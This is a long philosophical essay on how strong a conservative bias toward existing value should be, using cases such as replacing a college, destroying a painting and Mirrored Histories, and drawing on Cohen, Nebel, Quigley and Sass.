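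In their earlier paper *Millian Superiorities*, Arrhenius and Rabinowicz admit that they cannot agree on the lesson. Perhaps small worsenings never add up to a radical difference, and supposed superiorities disappear when we look at the steps between the goods. Or perhaps weak superiority can hold between two goods that are nearly equal. Their later paper suggests that the answer may vary with the subject. A break is easier to accept if a good life includes things such as achievement, but hard to believe in among pleasures that differ slightly in intensity, and scratches seem more like those pleasures.

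The conservative can reply that destruction differs in kind from damage, so the break belongs at the point where the painting ceases to exist. That is the most natural place for it, but survival also seems to come in degrees. A restorer might repaint 1 per cent of the canvas, or 2 per cent, and so on up to 100. If absolute priority applies only to the painting's existence, then somewhere in this series a good reason could justify one repainting, but nothing could justify repainting one percentage point more.

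### The objection from risk

Moving a Tintoretto to a museum where millions more people could see it might carry a one-in-a-billion chance of destroying it. If no gain can make up for losing the painting, it seems no gain can make up for a chance of losing it either, so the painting has to stay where it is. The curators also couldn't spend a penny on lighting or school visits if the same penny would make a fire slightly less likely.

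A note in *Millian Superiorities* distinguishes two ways to model a good that outranks all others, and both have strange results when applied to the Tintoretto. One model gives the painting infinite value. Infinite value multiplied by any chance above zero is still infinite, so a plan that gives the painting one chance in a billion of surviving counts as exactly as good as a plan that guarantees its survival. This protects the painting far too little. The other model, which is lexical, compares options by the painting's chance of survival first and considers everything else only if those chances are equal, much as a dictionary sorts words by their second letter only when the first letters match. This model ranks a higher chance of survival above a lower one, but even the smallest difference is decisive, so the painting can never travel.

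A bounded bias avoids both results. If the loss of the painting counts for 120 units, a one-in-a-billion chance of losing it counts for 0.00000012 units, and almost any benefit outweighs that. People also treat what they love most this way. A parent who drives a child to the beach accepts a tiny chance of the child's death for a pleasant afternoon, and nobody concludes that the parent doesn't cherish the child.

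Defenders of absolute priority might ignore any risk below some level. But small risks accumulate. Someone who runs a one-in-a-billion risk a billion times has about a 63 per cent chance of losing the painting, although each risk was small enough to ignore. The cut-off also creates another sudden break. If it is 1 per cent, a large gain could justify a risk of 0.99 per cent, but no gain could justify a risk of 1.01 per cent.

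A better defence treats absolute priority as a ban on deliberate destruction rather than a goal of keeping protected things in existence. If a curator in a flood can save two Tintorettos only by jamming a third under a door, the ban forbids sacrificing the third, even though the goal would favour it. Critics of such bans ask why it should be wrong to destroy one thing to prevent the destruction of two, a puzzle the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the paradox of deontology. The ban does let the painting travel, because the van's driver doesn't intend to crash. It also forbids Michelangelo's exchange, because he destroys David on purpose. It gives less guidance on plans that might require deliberate destruction later. If Michelangelo could begin the Eve with other stone, with a one-in-a-billion chance of having to break up David to finish it, the ban would forbid breaking up David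 but would not settle whether he may begin.

### Threshold deontology and the charge of arbitrariness

Moral philosophers have faced a similar problem with rules against killing and torture. Deontology is the view that some acts are wrong even when they have the best consequences. In its absolute form, it forbids killing one innocent person even to save a million. Many deontologists accept a threshold instead. *Deontology at the Threshold* (Alexander 2000) describes the version that the legal philosopher Michael Moore adopted in 1989. In Moore's version, we may not torture an innocent person to save two or three others from torture, but if enough people are at risk, we may, and perhaps must.

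Priority up to a threshold differs much from ordinary weighing of consequences only if the threshold is high. *Three Worries about Moderate Deontology* (Cook 2017) cites Thomas Nagel's suggestion that we may kill an innocent person only if nothing else would prevent some enormous evil, for example fifty other innocent deaths. Cook reads this as a ratio of about 50 to 1. He also thinks the threshold should vary with the rule, so that saving a few lives could justify a lie but not a murder. A conservative could similarly set a modest threshold for replacing buildings and an extremely high one for replacing people.

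Deontologists who set a high threshold nearly always agree with absolutists, because few real decisions involve stakes large enough to reach it. Moore thinks almost none of the decisions an interrogator faces would justify torture. Likewise, a conservative who required a replacement to be fifty times as valuable would refuse every offer in Cohen's examples. But there is no obvious limit to how valuable a replacement could be, and this requirement would not protect an existing thing from a replacement a thousand times as valuable.

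Deontological thresholds may not transfer to such cases. Alexander's description of them gives special weight to averting horrible consequences, as opposed to "merely making people quite well off". Fifty deaths are a disaster for fifty people who already exist. If Michelangelo never carves the Eve, the world lacks a beautiful statue, but nothing terrible happens to anyone. Someone could therefore hold that averting a disaster would justify destroying David but that no improvement ever would, so that the priority of existing value is absolute only against improvements. The usual arguments for thresholds don't refute this position, because they appeal to disasters.

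*The Rationality of Threshold Deontology* (2018), a chapter in Heidi Hurd's volume on Alexander's influence, opens with a summary of his main complaint, that thresholds are "hopelessly ad hoc and arbitrary". They look ad hoc because deontologists seem to have added them to escape terrible counterexamples, with no basis in the theory itself. They look arbitrary because nothing seems to explain why a threshold belongs at one point rather than another. If fifty deaths justify a killing and forty-nine do not, what is special about the fiftieth person? We can accept an arbitrary speed limit because somebody has to pick a number, but moral requirements are not supposed to be picked that way. In an earlier discussion, *Deontology and the Arbitrary*, Ellis (1992) objected that arbitrary stipulations would have no hold on us.

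*The Rationality of Threshold Deontology* answers the first part by looking at what happens below the threshold. If the duty not to kill defeats the duty to save two people because it is more stringent, then the duty to save a vast number can defeat it for the same reason. The threshold is the point at which the duty to save becomes the more stringent of the two. Cook reports an image that Moore uses for this and credits to Raz, in which water rises behind a dam and eventually spills over the top. The height of the dam explains both why it held the water back and why it stopped doing so.

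This reply suits the conservative bias well, because in Bader's inequality a threshold follows from any finite extra weight and needs no separate rule. But the reply removes whatever was absolute about near-absolute priority, since small gains count from the beginning and are simply outweighed. Considering risk leads to the same conclusion. Suppose the protection of a painting yields only to a gain of 1,000 units. If the protection were truly absolute below that level, a gain of 999 could not justify a one-in-a-billion risk to the painting. To avoid this, the required gain has to shrink in proportion to the risk, in this case to a millionth of a unit. A protection that shrinks in this way is an ordinary weight of 1,000. Near-absolute priority is then a large but bounded bias, and we still have to choose between a margin and a multiplier.

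The second part of the charge, about where the threshold lies, is harder to answer. Cook proposes to locate thresholds democratically, by appealing to people's commonsense moral intuitions. This would stop any one philosopher from picking a favourite number, but agreement about a number would not explain why it was right. People's intuitions about killing also rest on rules they have known since childhood, whereas few people have considered how much better a replacement statue must be to justify destroying an existing one.

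Others say that the threshold is vague. *Arbitrariness and the threshold for moral status* (2025) examines this reply in a related debate about which beings matter morally and how much. A threshold is arbitrary if we lack sufficient justification for its position, and vague if, within some range, it is indeterminate whether something has passed it. The paper argues that calling a threshold vague doesn't remove the arbitrariness, because the vague range has its own boundaries. Vagueness is also easier to tolerate when little depends on it, as when parents tell children that they may play outside until dark.

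If the bias is bounded, it matters little which side of the threshold a nearby offer falls on. If the collector's bias is worth about 20 units and a new painting offers a gain of 20.1, the case for the exchange is only barely stronger than the case against it, so a mistake either way matters little by the collector's own standards. Under absolute priority, however, an arbitrary line separates cases where a good enough offer would justify the exchange from cases where no offer could, so the side a case falls on makes an unlimited difference.

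### Absolute priority for persons only

A conservative could give paintings and buildings a bounded bias and reserve absolute priority for persons. That line seems less arbitrary than one between drawing number 400 and drawing number 401. Deontologists generally think we owe duties to particular people, who may complain if we break those duties. A parent who replaced a child with a happier one would wrong the child, but Michelangelo would wrong nobody by breaking up David, at least if nobody else has a claim to it. Nebel's idea of status value, the value of something worth caring about for its own sake, doesn't distinguish persons from paintings. People are the clearest examples of things that have it, but Quigley notes that Nebel favours extending it to ecosystems and works of art.

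The usual grounds for treating persons differently, such as autonomy or the capacity to reason, also come in degrees. We can imagine a series of beings from a mouse to an adult human, each with slightly more mental capacity than the last. If absolute priority begins at some level, a being at that level has unlimited protection that a nearly identical being just below it lacks. *Arbitrariness and the threshold for moral status* considers the reply that a threshold can mark a real change, as when water freezes. It argues that a law of nature explains why water freezes at a particular temperature, but nothing comparable explains why full moral status should begin at a particular level of autonomy.

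The paper accepts that we need such thresholds but argues that crossing one should make only a moderate difference to a being's status, and that any large difference should come mainly from how far the being is above or below the threshold. On that view, no threshold could separate absolute protection from bounded protection. Worse for the conservative, if distance above the threshold matters, some people will have higher status than others, and beings with far greater capacities than ours will have higher status than any of us. The paper concludes that we cannot consistently hold both that all persons are equal and that persons have much higher status than other animals.

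A defender can refuse to let distance count and accept an arbitrary line in order to treat all persons as equals. Many people would rather accept such a line than rank human beings by their powers of reasoning. The objection from risk still applies to persons, as the drive to the beach illustrates, so the rule is most plausible as a ban on deliberately killing someone to make room for someone better. But that ban is a familiar individual right and doesn't depend on a bias toward what exists. It also protects only individuals. A language, a religion or the human species could end without anyone being killed, if the last people to carry it on had no successors, and absolute priority for persons would give no reason to prevent that loss.

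## How the reason for the bias affects its strength

A bounded bias could be a fixed margin, a multiplier or something else, and which one it is should depend on why existing things deserve extra weight. The bias should be stronger for things that more people love if the reason is that people have grown attached to them, and for things with more to lose if the reason is that destruction is bad for the thing itself. Philosophers who defend the bias usually say little about its strength, so we often have to infer it from their theories.

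Suppose the trustees of a small, four-hundred-year-old college could close it and use its land and endowment to found a new one. The old college is worth 100 units and the new one would be worth 110.

### Extra value from existing

On Bader's reading of Cohen, the old college has an intrinsic value of 100 plus a particular value, Δ, because it exists. Bader also describes an alternative on which existence adds no value, but the right response to a valuable thing is to favour it once it exists. He thinks Cohen meant the first, partly because Cohen wanted the bias to help people decide which of several existing things to save, which requires amounts they can add up and compare.

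Bader works out what follows from different ways of setting Δ but doesn't choose between them. If existence itself supplies the extra value, that naturally suggests a fixed margin, because existence doesn't come in degrees. The college and its bicycle shed should then get the same Δ. If Δ comes from being a valuable thing that exists, it could grow with the value, as it does under a multiplier. Either way, Δ doesn't depend on how many people love the college or how long it has stood.

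Geoffrey Brennan and Alan Hamlin's *Conservative Value* (2016) offers a related account, in which the reason to keep something depends on what actually exists. This gives us a reason to keep the old college, but no such reason to favor the new one while it is only a plan. Here too, age and popularity seem irrelevant to the strength of the reason, since a college that opened last week exists just as much as one that opened in the seventeenth century.

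Sass, citing Brennan and Hamlin, considers whether existence can add value and finds the idea odd. Philosophers don't usually count existence as a property of a thing, so it is unclear how it could make the thing better. It is also unclear why it would add value to a cathedral but not to a cinema. Nebel gives a plainer counterexample, a pleasant sensation. It exists and is good for its own sake, but nobody has a reason to keep it when a slightly better one is available. The bias seems to be zero here however great the pleasure is. So the strength of the bias must depend on something about the thing besides its value and existence, whether the bias works as a margin or a multiplier.

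*Warrants to conserve* (2021) defends the view that certain properties of a thing, or the value that arises from them, directly justify conserving it. The college's architecture and teaching style might be such properties, while the pleasantness of a sensation presumably is not. The strength of the bias would then depend on how far a thing has the relevant properties, much like a multiplier that applies only to some of its value.

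Sass's own proposal is that the bias comes from historical significance, which a thing has when it puts people in touch with a shared heritage. Preserving the thing is a way of respecting that heritage, and the respect we owe may be out of proportion to the thing's value. In support, he describes an executive who grieves over replacing an old office with a slightly better one. The grief would seem odd, and hardly less odd if both offices generated enormous amounts of economic activity. In that case, at least, the reason for regret doesn't grow with the value of what is lost.

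Historical significance seems to grow with age. Sass notes that ancient objects may be more significant because they are so old, but he also thinks a site may deserve more protection if it still matters to a living culture. His example is burial grounds, which we may have stronger reason to preserve for an existing people than for one that died out long ago. On this view, the old college's four centuries count in its favour, and count for more if its members still keep up its traditions.

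A consequentialist can agree that history matters and include it in the value of the college. Suppose the college's history is worth 15 units and we forgot to count it. The old college is then worth 115, which is more than the replacement's 110, so it should stay even if there is no bias. *Cohen-Conservatism revisited* reports that a participant at Cohen's workshop made this point more generally, arguing that some feature must make it reasonable to prefer the old thing, and that we could always redescribe that feature as extra value. Anyone who estimates the strength of the bias from a case like the college therefore risks counting history twice.

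Sass tries to avoid this problem with a case in which both sides have the same history. A town could build a cathedral that would one day become as significant as the one it already has. He thinks the reason to preserve the existing cathedral might still be stronger than the reason to build the new one. If he is right, some of the bias remains after we count history as value, though the case doesn't show how much.

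The bias should also be distinguished from a reluctance to cause disruption. *Practical conservatism*, by Brennan and Hamlin, defends a preference for the status quo based on facts about social organisation and the role of conventions, without appealing to any specifically conservative value. The strength of that preference should depend on how much trouble a change would cause. In Nebel's *Status Quo Bias*, a genie offers to switch Britain to driving on the right, with new signs and new memories for every driver, so that the change causes no accidents. Many people would say that Parliament then has no reason to prefer the left. If a similar genie could move every student and contract to the new college without disruption, the practical reason to keep the old college would disappear, but Cohen's reason would remain.

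Bader doubts that giving existing things extra value is the right way to express Cohen's idea. Cohen complained that his opponents treat things as mere containers of value, and adding more value to the container is a strange answer to that complaint. Inevitable replacements are also a problem. Suppose the old college is certain to close and one particular successor is certain to open. Both exist whatever the trustees do, so the bias favours both equally and gives no ground for regret. Now suppose the trustees can choose between two successors of equal worth. It would be strange if this choice made the closure regrettable, but if it doesn't, the bias seems to be about whether *some* college fills the place rather than about any particular one. Bader thinks it is more promising to say that existing things have a status that people must respect.

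### Valuing as a disposition to preserve

The philosopher Samuel Scheffler traces the bias to the attitude of valuing. As Nebel explains the view, someone who values a thing sees themselves as having reasons to respond to it in certain ways, such as preserving it. If the thing is worth valuing, they do have those reasons. Valuing also involves attachment, which requires acquaintance, and nobody can be acquainted with a college that doesn't exist yet. The alumni can therefore value the old college but not the new one, even if they would come to value the new one just as much.

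Scheffler set out the idea in a lecture summarised in the University of Oxford's *Conservatism, Temporal Bias, and Future Generations* (2015). He argued that this conservative disposition strongly supports a concern for the survival and flourishing of our successors. Someone who values a college, for example, presumably wants it to have students long after their own death, so the claim is less paradoxical than it sounds.

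The strength of the bias therefore seems to differ from person to person. An alumna who has organised her life around the old college has a strong reason to keep it. A neighbour who knows it is a good college but doesn't care about it has no such reason. The neighbour isn't making a mistake, because Scheffler holds that nobody is obliged to care about every valuable thing. The alumna has her reason only if the college is worth valuing, but that reason wouldn't automatically be stronger if the college were better. So there is no single threshold for replacing it. If the college is worth 100, the alumna might want a replacement worth 150, while the neighbour would settle for 101.

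Nebel thinks this leaves too much unprotected. He says he doesn't value opera, Christianity, Slavic literature or his readers' children, but that it would be wrong to let any of them be destroyed if he could easily prevent it. He argues that the reason can't always be harm to the people who do value them. Suppose you would lose something you value, become even more attached to its replacement, and end up very slightly better off. Nebel thinks he should still prevent the loss if he easily can, even though it wouldn't harm you, all things considered. He also thinks we should preserve great works of art that nobody appreciates, and planets nobody has ever seen.

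The example of the planets is less convincing than that of the works of art. *Cohen-Conservatism revisited* reports that a participant at Cohen's workshop observed that people feel no pull to cherish things too far away ever to affect them, or to regret it if God swaps those things for better ones. Perhaps the bias requires some connection to us, but Chappell wasn't sure. He imagined irradiating the organisms in a lake that has been frozen over for millennia to make them more interesting, and found the idea repugnant even though nobody has any history with the lake.

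### What closure does to the college

On Nebel's own theory, we can have reason to preserve such things even if no one values them. If a thing has status value, we have reason to want things to go well for it, and so to preserve it when that would be good for it. A sculpture can qualify, since grinding it up seems even worse for it than chipping it. A college could qualify too, because closing it ends its ability to do its work. The Nazi Party doesn't qualify because, although survival might be good for it, it isn't worth caring about for its own sake.

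Nebel doesn't say how strong the reason is. In his earlier paper on status quo bias, he wrote that conservatives may disagree about its strength, both in general and in particular contexts. But his theory suggests that if the reason to preserve the college is that closure would be bad for it, the reason should be stronger when closure would be worse for the college.

Nebel explains why death is bad by comparing a whole life that ends now with a longer one. By the same method, closure deprives the old college of the good years it would otherwise have had. It has a great deal to lose if it could thrive for another three centuries, but much less if it will run out of money in five years, however old it is. So age has no weight of its own on Nebel's view, whereas on Sass's view it is one of the main sources of the bias's strength. Some things lose nothing by ending. A chalk drawing on a footpath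 may be worse off if someone scrubs it away an hour after the artist finishes, but it may gain nothing from lasting forever.

No reason of this kind favors the better college before it exists. Nebel accepts the common view that existence can't be better for something than never existing, because if it never existed, there would be nothing for which that was worse. This explains the asymmetry between the two colleges better than the mere fact that one already exists. The extra 10 units must then matter for some other reason, such as the good the new college would do for its students. The trustees have to weigh that good against the harm to the old college, and the theory doesn't imply that this harm is a fixed fraction of the old college's value.

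Status value is not an amount of goodness for people to promote, so a college that is twice as good need not have twice as strong a claim to protection. Appealing to status might also avoid the unequal protection that a multiplier would give persons, but only if the strength of the reason doesn't depend on what a person would lose. If it does, someone with fifty happy years ahead still gets more protection than someone with five. A defender would therefore have to let status set the strength of the reason and use the harm only to explain why the reason exists.

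### What closure does to the people attached to it

Quigley holds that the harm that matters is harm to people. Those who spend time with a thing become sensitive to its features and come to rely on its place in their lives, and losing it hurts them. He replaces Scheffler's notion of acquaintance with familiarity, partly because familiarity clearly comes in degrees. It depends on both the intensity and the duration of contact. A mechanic can become deeply familiar with a car by rebuilding its engine over a few weeks, while familiarity with a home usually takes years of half-noticed contact. Time alone isn't enough, since a scholar too absorbed in work to notice the surroundings could live somewhere for decades and hardly become attached to it. Yet someone may become attached to a stray dog within days, even against their will.

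Quigley's view therefore implies that the bias is stronger for things that people have known longer or more closely. He doesn't discuss how to add up the harm to different people, but if we add it as we add other harms, the number of people also matters. Suppose the closure harms each attached person by 0.02 units. With 1,000 attached people, the total harm is 20 and the new college must be worth more than 120. With 10,000, the harm is 200 and it must be worth more than 300. The bias could then protect a huge, mediocre college much more than a small, excellent one, which is not what Cohen had in mind when he defended All Souls.

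On this part of Quigley's account, the bias is bounded. For a given college and group of people, the margin is fixed, because the harm is the same whether the replacement is slightly better or a hundred times better. The harm is also often temporary. Quigley describes grief, then transition, then an opening up to something new, though he adds that after a traumatic loss the last stage may never come. If the new college would do more good every year for centuries, one generation's grief would be small by comparison.

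Quigley's margin may not reflect a bias in Cohen's sense. The values of 100 and 110 leave out side effects such as grief, and his margin consists mostly of grief, which even a convinced maximiser would count. Quigley accepts this, writing that in the last analysis there is "no conflict between conservatism and value maximization".

He also argues that we shouldn't train ourselves out of forming attachments, because people who accept some of what they have as given are likely to be more content. On this basis, the disposition should be as strong as makes lives go best, which is partly a question for psychology. Quigley says only that it should be moderate, and he allows that in principle we might turn out to be better off getting rid of it. This standard is also hard to apply to a single decision, because a person who stops to calculate whether contentment is worth more than a particular upgrade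 has already lost some of that contentment. Quigley suggests that people have limited time for deliberation and spend it on close calls, so a conservative disposition keeps them from having to consider many possible changes. That is good advice for someone wondering whether to move house, but it helps the trustees less, since they already have a proposal to consider.

The accounts differ on what makes the bias stronger. In the table, an asterisk marks an answer the author states or directly implies. Answers without an asterisk are inferences.

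| Account | Value of the college | Harm of closing it | Number of people attached | Length of attachment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bader's reading of Cohen | Left open* | No | No | No |
| Brennan and Hamlin | Possibly | No | No | No |
| Scheffler | Only as a condition | No | Not for any one person's reason | Probably |
| Nebel | Not directly | Yes, harm to the college | No* | No* |
| Quigley | No* | Yes, harm to people* | Yes | Yes* |

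### Bringing the old college back

Suppose the trustees went ahead. The old college closed last month and the new one, worth 110, has just opened. A donor now offers to undo everything, which would mean closing the new college and reopening the old one with the same members and buildings. (If the result would be only a replica of the old college, the offer is just another replacement.)

If the bias protects whatever exists, it now favours the new college over the old one. With a multiplier of 1.2, anything that replaces the new college, which is worth 110, must be worth more than 132. The old college is worth 100, too little to replace it. According to Quigley, Cohen accepted that his view favours the new college here, but he regarded this as a shortcoming and appealed to personal attachment to address it.

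Bader shows that this change of sides also means the trustees should dread the replacement beforehand but be glad of it afterward. Before the replacement, they stand to lose 120 units, counting the old college's particular value, and to gain only 110. Once the new college exists, it has particular value of its own, 22 units under the same multiplier, so the trustees have lost 120 units and gained 132.

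Nebel thinks a conservative should want to restore a valuable thing that has been replaced. He imagines that All Souls starts admitting undergraduates, hosts birthday parties for small children and becomes a Christian rock label, and that its fellows could reverse all this immediately afterwards. Cohen would surely have supported the reversal, but a bias toward existing things gives a reason to keep the record label. Nebel also imagines that we have a forgery by Averroës of the lost second book of Aristotle's *Poetics*, and could get the original back only by destroying the forgery. He thinks our loyalty should lie with the original.

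Nebel's own theory gives a less definite answer. It may support restoring the old thing if resuming its existence would be good for it, but the replacement may also be worth caring about for its own sake, which would give us some reason not to destroy it. Nebel thinks the right choice "probably depends on the case". He favors the original in both of his examples because the forgery and the record label are less worth caring about, but he accepts that in other cases we should keep the successor.

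Quigley objects that these examples avoid the problem, because anyone would replace a bad All Souls with a good one, with or without a conservative bias. The hard case is one like the donor's offer, where the new college is at least as good as the old one. Quigley thinks Nebel's theory, if anything, favours the new college in that case, because the old one has already suffered the harm of closing and the new one hasn't.

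Nebel could reply that the old college still has something to gain. If closure is bad because it shortens the college's whole history, reopening would reduce that harm by lengthening that history. But this doesn't favour the old college over the new one if each could expect another three centuries, because they would have the same amount to gain or lose. The new college would also end almost as soon as it began, before achieving anything, and Nebel thinks it is bad for things to end prematurely.

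On Quigley's view, the bias favours the old college at first, because its former members are still attached to it and nobody has had time to become attached to the new one. As the old attachments fade over the years and new ones form, the reason to restore the old college is replaced by a reason to keep the new one. Nebel described the same pattern in discussing Scheffler's theory, and found it plausible because we shouldn't have to stay loyal forever to whatever we first valued.

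Suppose, for illustration, that the old college is worth 100 units and the new one 110, leaving attachment aside. Attachment to the old college adds 20 units on the day it closes and halves every ten years. Attachment to the new college starts at zero and grows by as much as the old attachment declines. On the first day, the old college scores 120 and the new one 110, so the trustees should accept the donor's offer. After about four years, the old college's lead in attachment falls below the new college's 10-unit advantage in value, and from then on the new college should stay. The two attachments are equal after ten years, and later the bias favours the new college. If the new college had been worth more than 120 from the start, there would never have been a case for going back. A replacement good enough to justify the loss therefore stays justified, which is a point in favour of Quigley's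 answer.

The weakness is that people can exploit the delay. If trustees wrongly close a college worth keeping, they need only resist the donor for four years until the reason to reverse their decision runs out. Denying wrongful replacements any protection from the passage of time would address this, but that principle would be about wrongdoing rather than attachment.

Nebel raises a different difficulty. If people can't be attached to what no longer exists, the former members must be attached to a memory or mental picture of the old college. But people also have pictures of things that have never existed. If a picture of the past can give them a reason to restore something, it is hard to see why a picture of the future can't give them a reason to create something. If it can, existing things have no special position. Nebel considers the reply that memories are usually more detailed and accurate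 than imaginings, but Quigley points out that they aren't always.

Quigley accepts that, as a consequence, attachment can favour something that has never existed. He imagines a person who has spent many years designing a dream home, down to the decor. He thinks it would be better to build them that house than a very different one that is slightly more valuable, even if they would eventually come to prefer the other. This matters for the original decision as well as for the donor's offer. If an architect and a group of future teachers have spent ten years planning the new college, their attachment to the plan counts against the alumni's attachment. If enough people are attached to the plan, the bias could disappear or even favour the replacement before it is built.

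## Thought experiments as a way to estimate the strength

Theories of the bias rarely specify its strength, but we might be able to estimate it from people's judgements about particular cases. Suppose a collector owns a painting worth 100 units and can get a better one only by destroying the first. The collector receives a series of offers that differ only in the value of the replacement. If the collector refuses replacements worth 105, 110 and 118, hesitates at 120 and accepts one worth 122, the bias seems to be worth between 18 and 22 units.

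With a second painting, we can work out a rule that combines a multiplier *k* and a fixed margin *m*. If the threshold is 125 for a painting worth 100 and 65 for one worth 50, then 100*k* + *m* = 125 and 50*k* + *m* = 65, so *k* is 1.2 and *m* is 5. We can test the rule with a third painting. It predicts a threshold of 17 for a painting worth 10, so it is wrong if the collector refuses any replacement worth less than 40.

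The difficulty is keeping everything else the same. We observe a gap between the value we assigned to the old painting and the value a replacement must have before the collector accepts it. That gap is Δ + *u*, where *u* is any value of the old painting that we failed to count. A gap of 20 could be a bias of 20, a bias of 5 with 15 units of overlooked value, or no bias with 20 units of overlooked value.

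### Why Cohen's own cases measure the bias poorly

In *Conservatism Reconsidered*, O'Brien (2021) argues that our judgements about Cohen's cases don't favour conservatism over standard views on which only value matters. In All Souls Enhancement, one of the cases O'Brien examines, the college would be transformed into something better that lacks a distinctive kind of value the old college has. People who believe in several kinds of value could be reluctant to lose one of them even if they had no bias toward what exists. They might feel just as strongly about a chance to create that kind of value where it had never existed.

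We could check this by adding a second college, just like the first, that will stay as it is whatever happens. Changing the first college would then no longer remove that kind of value from the world. Any remaining reluctance would be better evidence of a bias, and its size would be a better estimate of the bias's strength.

Comparing the Tintoretto with the Picasso has the same defect, because a Venetian altarpiece and a Cubist portrait are beautiful in different ways. Michelangelo's David and Eve are better matched, because they have the same sculptor and the same stone.

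Sass argues that a person who simply maximises value can explain many of Cohen's cases. The customs of All Souls may be valuable for their own sake, and may also raise morale and bind the members together. The pen that Lincoln used to sign the Emancipation Proclamation plausibly has a value that an identical pen lacks. Such historical significance is part of *u*, and it is common in Cohen's examples.

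Stipulating that the replacement is better all things considered doesn't help much, because, as Sass points out, readers may not absorb the stipulation. If our ordinary concept of value already ties a thing's value to the strength of our reasons to keep it, then readers who feel that the old building should stay may simply be judging it more valuable, even though the philosopher has assigned it a lower value.

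Sass's better cases compare keeping a thing with creating it. Suppose a town must choose between a war memorial and a theme park. It might refuse to demolish an existing memorial for the park, yet build the park if the site were empty. Overlooked value in the memorial can't easily explain this pattern, because it should count in favour of building the memorial too. So we can find how much the park must be worth in each case and subtract, which cancels out whatever we forgot to count about memorials in general. If the park must be worth 130 to justify demolition but only 105 to be the better thing to build, then 25 units come from the difference between preserving and creating.

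The 25 units may still include the disrespect shown by demolition. Sass says that tearing the memorial down could grossly disrespect the war dead, whereas building a smaller memorial than planned would not insult them. He uses respect to explain why we have stronger reason to preserve, so for him it belongs in the total. A maximiser might instead count the insult as one more bad effect of demolition.

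Sass draws a modest conclusion from such cases. His "Minimal Value Conservatism" holds only that some existing sources of value ought to be preserved even when they could be replaced by something of greater value. A single good example would prove it, even if the replacement were only 0.1% better and nothing else deserved the same protection. The Minimal view therefore implies that the bias is above zero for some things, but not how large it is.

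### Whether a measurement carries over

Even if we isolated a bias of 20 units for a statue, applying that figure to a college would assume that existing makes the same difference in both cases. *The Significance of Value Additivity* (Brown 2020) discusses an argument of this form by James Rachels. Two men each set out to drown a cousin. One does it, while the other finds the cousin already drowning and stands by. The two seem equally bad, so Rachels concluded that whether one kills or lets die makes no moral difference in euthanasia either. Shelly Kagan objected that such arguments covertly assume that value is additive, that is, that the value of a whole is the sum of the values of its parts.

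Kant's view of happiness is a counterexample to the general pattern. As Brown presents it, happiness makes things better when the happy person is virtuous and worse when the person is vicious. Anyone who measured the value of happiness using only virtuous people would get a positive number, which would be wrong for vicious people.

Brown thinks the trouble lies in a naive form of additivity, where the value of two facts together is always the sum of their separate values. This would make every fact's value zero, because a fact combined with itself is the same fact, so its value would have to equal twice itself. A version that avoids double-counting is compatible with Kant's view. So even people who think value adds up can't assume that a difference they find in one pair of cases will be the same in another.

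We therefore need to measure the conservative bias separately for each kind of thing. The bias might depend on a combination of existing and being historically significant, in which case an estimate based on cathedrals would be useless for cinemas.

### Mirrored Histories

O'Brien's own case compares the two endless histories from the discussion of absolute priority, and it lacks most of the features that spoil Cohen's. In the first history, a valuable object has always existed but perishes at a certain moment. In the second, the same object appears at that moment and lasts forever. The question is whether either history is better, setting self-interest aside.

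The same object exists for an endless time in both histories, so neither seems to contain more value than the other, or a different kind of value. O'Brien argues that if people with Cohen's attitude prefer the second history, their judgement supports his conservatism over a wide range of views that have no bias toward existing value.

The bias can't give this verdict if it covers only things that exist now, because someone comparing whole histories isn't judging them from any particular date. O'Brien distinguishes things that presently exist from things that will exist whatever we do. The object in Mirrored Histories exists whichever history we choose, so a bias toward the second kind can favour the history in which it survives. Quigley thinks this version also handles a more ordinary case. Suppose a valuable thing will certainly exist in a few years, and we can act today to prevent its destruction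 in the distant future. A bias toward what presently exists gives us no reason to act, but it seems that a conservative should.

### Lowering the value of the surviving object

A preference for the second history shows only that the bias is greater than zero. To estimate its strength, O'Brien suggests making the object less and less valuable in the second history until the preference disappears. That point would show how strong the bias is.

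To keep the arithmetic simple, we can assume at first that the object lasts 1,000 years in each history. In the first history, it is worth 100 units over its whole existence and then perishes. If we still prefer the second history when the object there is worth 95 or 90 units, but have no preference when it is worth 80, then the loss in the first history counts for 20 units, because 100 − 20 = 80.

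As a fixed margin, the bias is 20. As a multiplier, *k*, it depends on where we apply the extra weight. If we subtract a penalty for the object that perishes, the penalty is a fifth of 100, so *k* is 1.2. If we instead add a bonus for the object that survives, *k* × 80 = 100, so *k* is 1.25. The penalty method matches ordinary replacements, where the multiplier applies to the thing that would be destroyed.

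Pretending that the time is 1,000 years undermines the case, though, because the second history needs endless time to contain no loss. An object that lasts for a limited time ends in both histories, unless time itself stops with it, and it isn't clear that stopping along with everything else is better than perishing.

But endless time makes total values much harder to compare. If the object is worth 1 unit a year, its total value is infinite in both histories, and it remains infinite if we cut the object's value in the second to 0.8 units a year, or even a thousandth of a unit. No such reduction would be large enough to change how the totals compare. This is a small instance of a problem that Bostrom (2011), in *Infinite Ethics*, raises for every theory that ranks outcomes by their total value. In a world with infinite value, such theories may imply that nothing anyone does makes an ethical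 difference.

We could instead add up the years outward in both directions from the moment when the histories diverge. After *n* years in each direction, the first history contains *n* units. If the object in the second is worth 0.99 units a year, the second contains 0.99*n*. The shortfall is 0.01*n*, which passes 20 units after 2,000 years and keeps growing. So even the slightest reduction eventually outweighs a loss of any fixed, finite weight. A person who still prefers the second history after a 1 per cent cut either gives the loss infinite weight or, much more likely, is not adding up the years at all.

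The result also depends on where in time we start adding up value. *Infinite utility* (2021) explains that in many proposals for extending utilitarianism to infinite worlds, the order of events in time determines the order in which we add up their value. Suppose the object is worth 1 unit a year in both histories. If we start at the moment of divergence, the histories tie at every step. If we start 50 years later, every window wide enough to reach back past that moment covers 100 more years of the object in the second history than in the first. The second history then always leads by 100 units, so it would look better even without any bias. The moment of divergence is the natural place to start because it makes the histories mirror images, but the case doesn't require us to start there.

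The practical alternative is to ask about value per year instead of total value. If we have no preference once the surviving object is worth 0.8 units a year, avoiding the loss is worth a fifth of the object's yearly value. This figure suits a multiplier better than a fixed margin. It isn't the same quantity as Δ, though, and to convert one into the other we would have to decide how long the object would have lasted.

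### Other explanations of the preference

Perhaps people prefer the second history because they want the object around. O'Brien anticipates this, and Quigley describes the solution, which is to stipulate that the chooser will live alongside the object for their whole life in both histories. In one, the object comes into existence just before the chooser becomes conscious, and in the other, it perishes just after the chooser permanently loses consciousness.

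The stipulation doesn't remove a preference for things that get better over time, since the first history goes from something to nothing and the second from nothing to something. We could test for this by comparing two objects that never perish, one that doubles in value at a certain moment and one that halves. If people prefer the one that doubles as strongly as they prefer the second history, we can learn little about destruction from Mirrored Histories.

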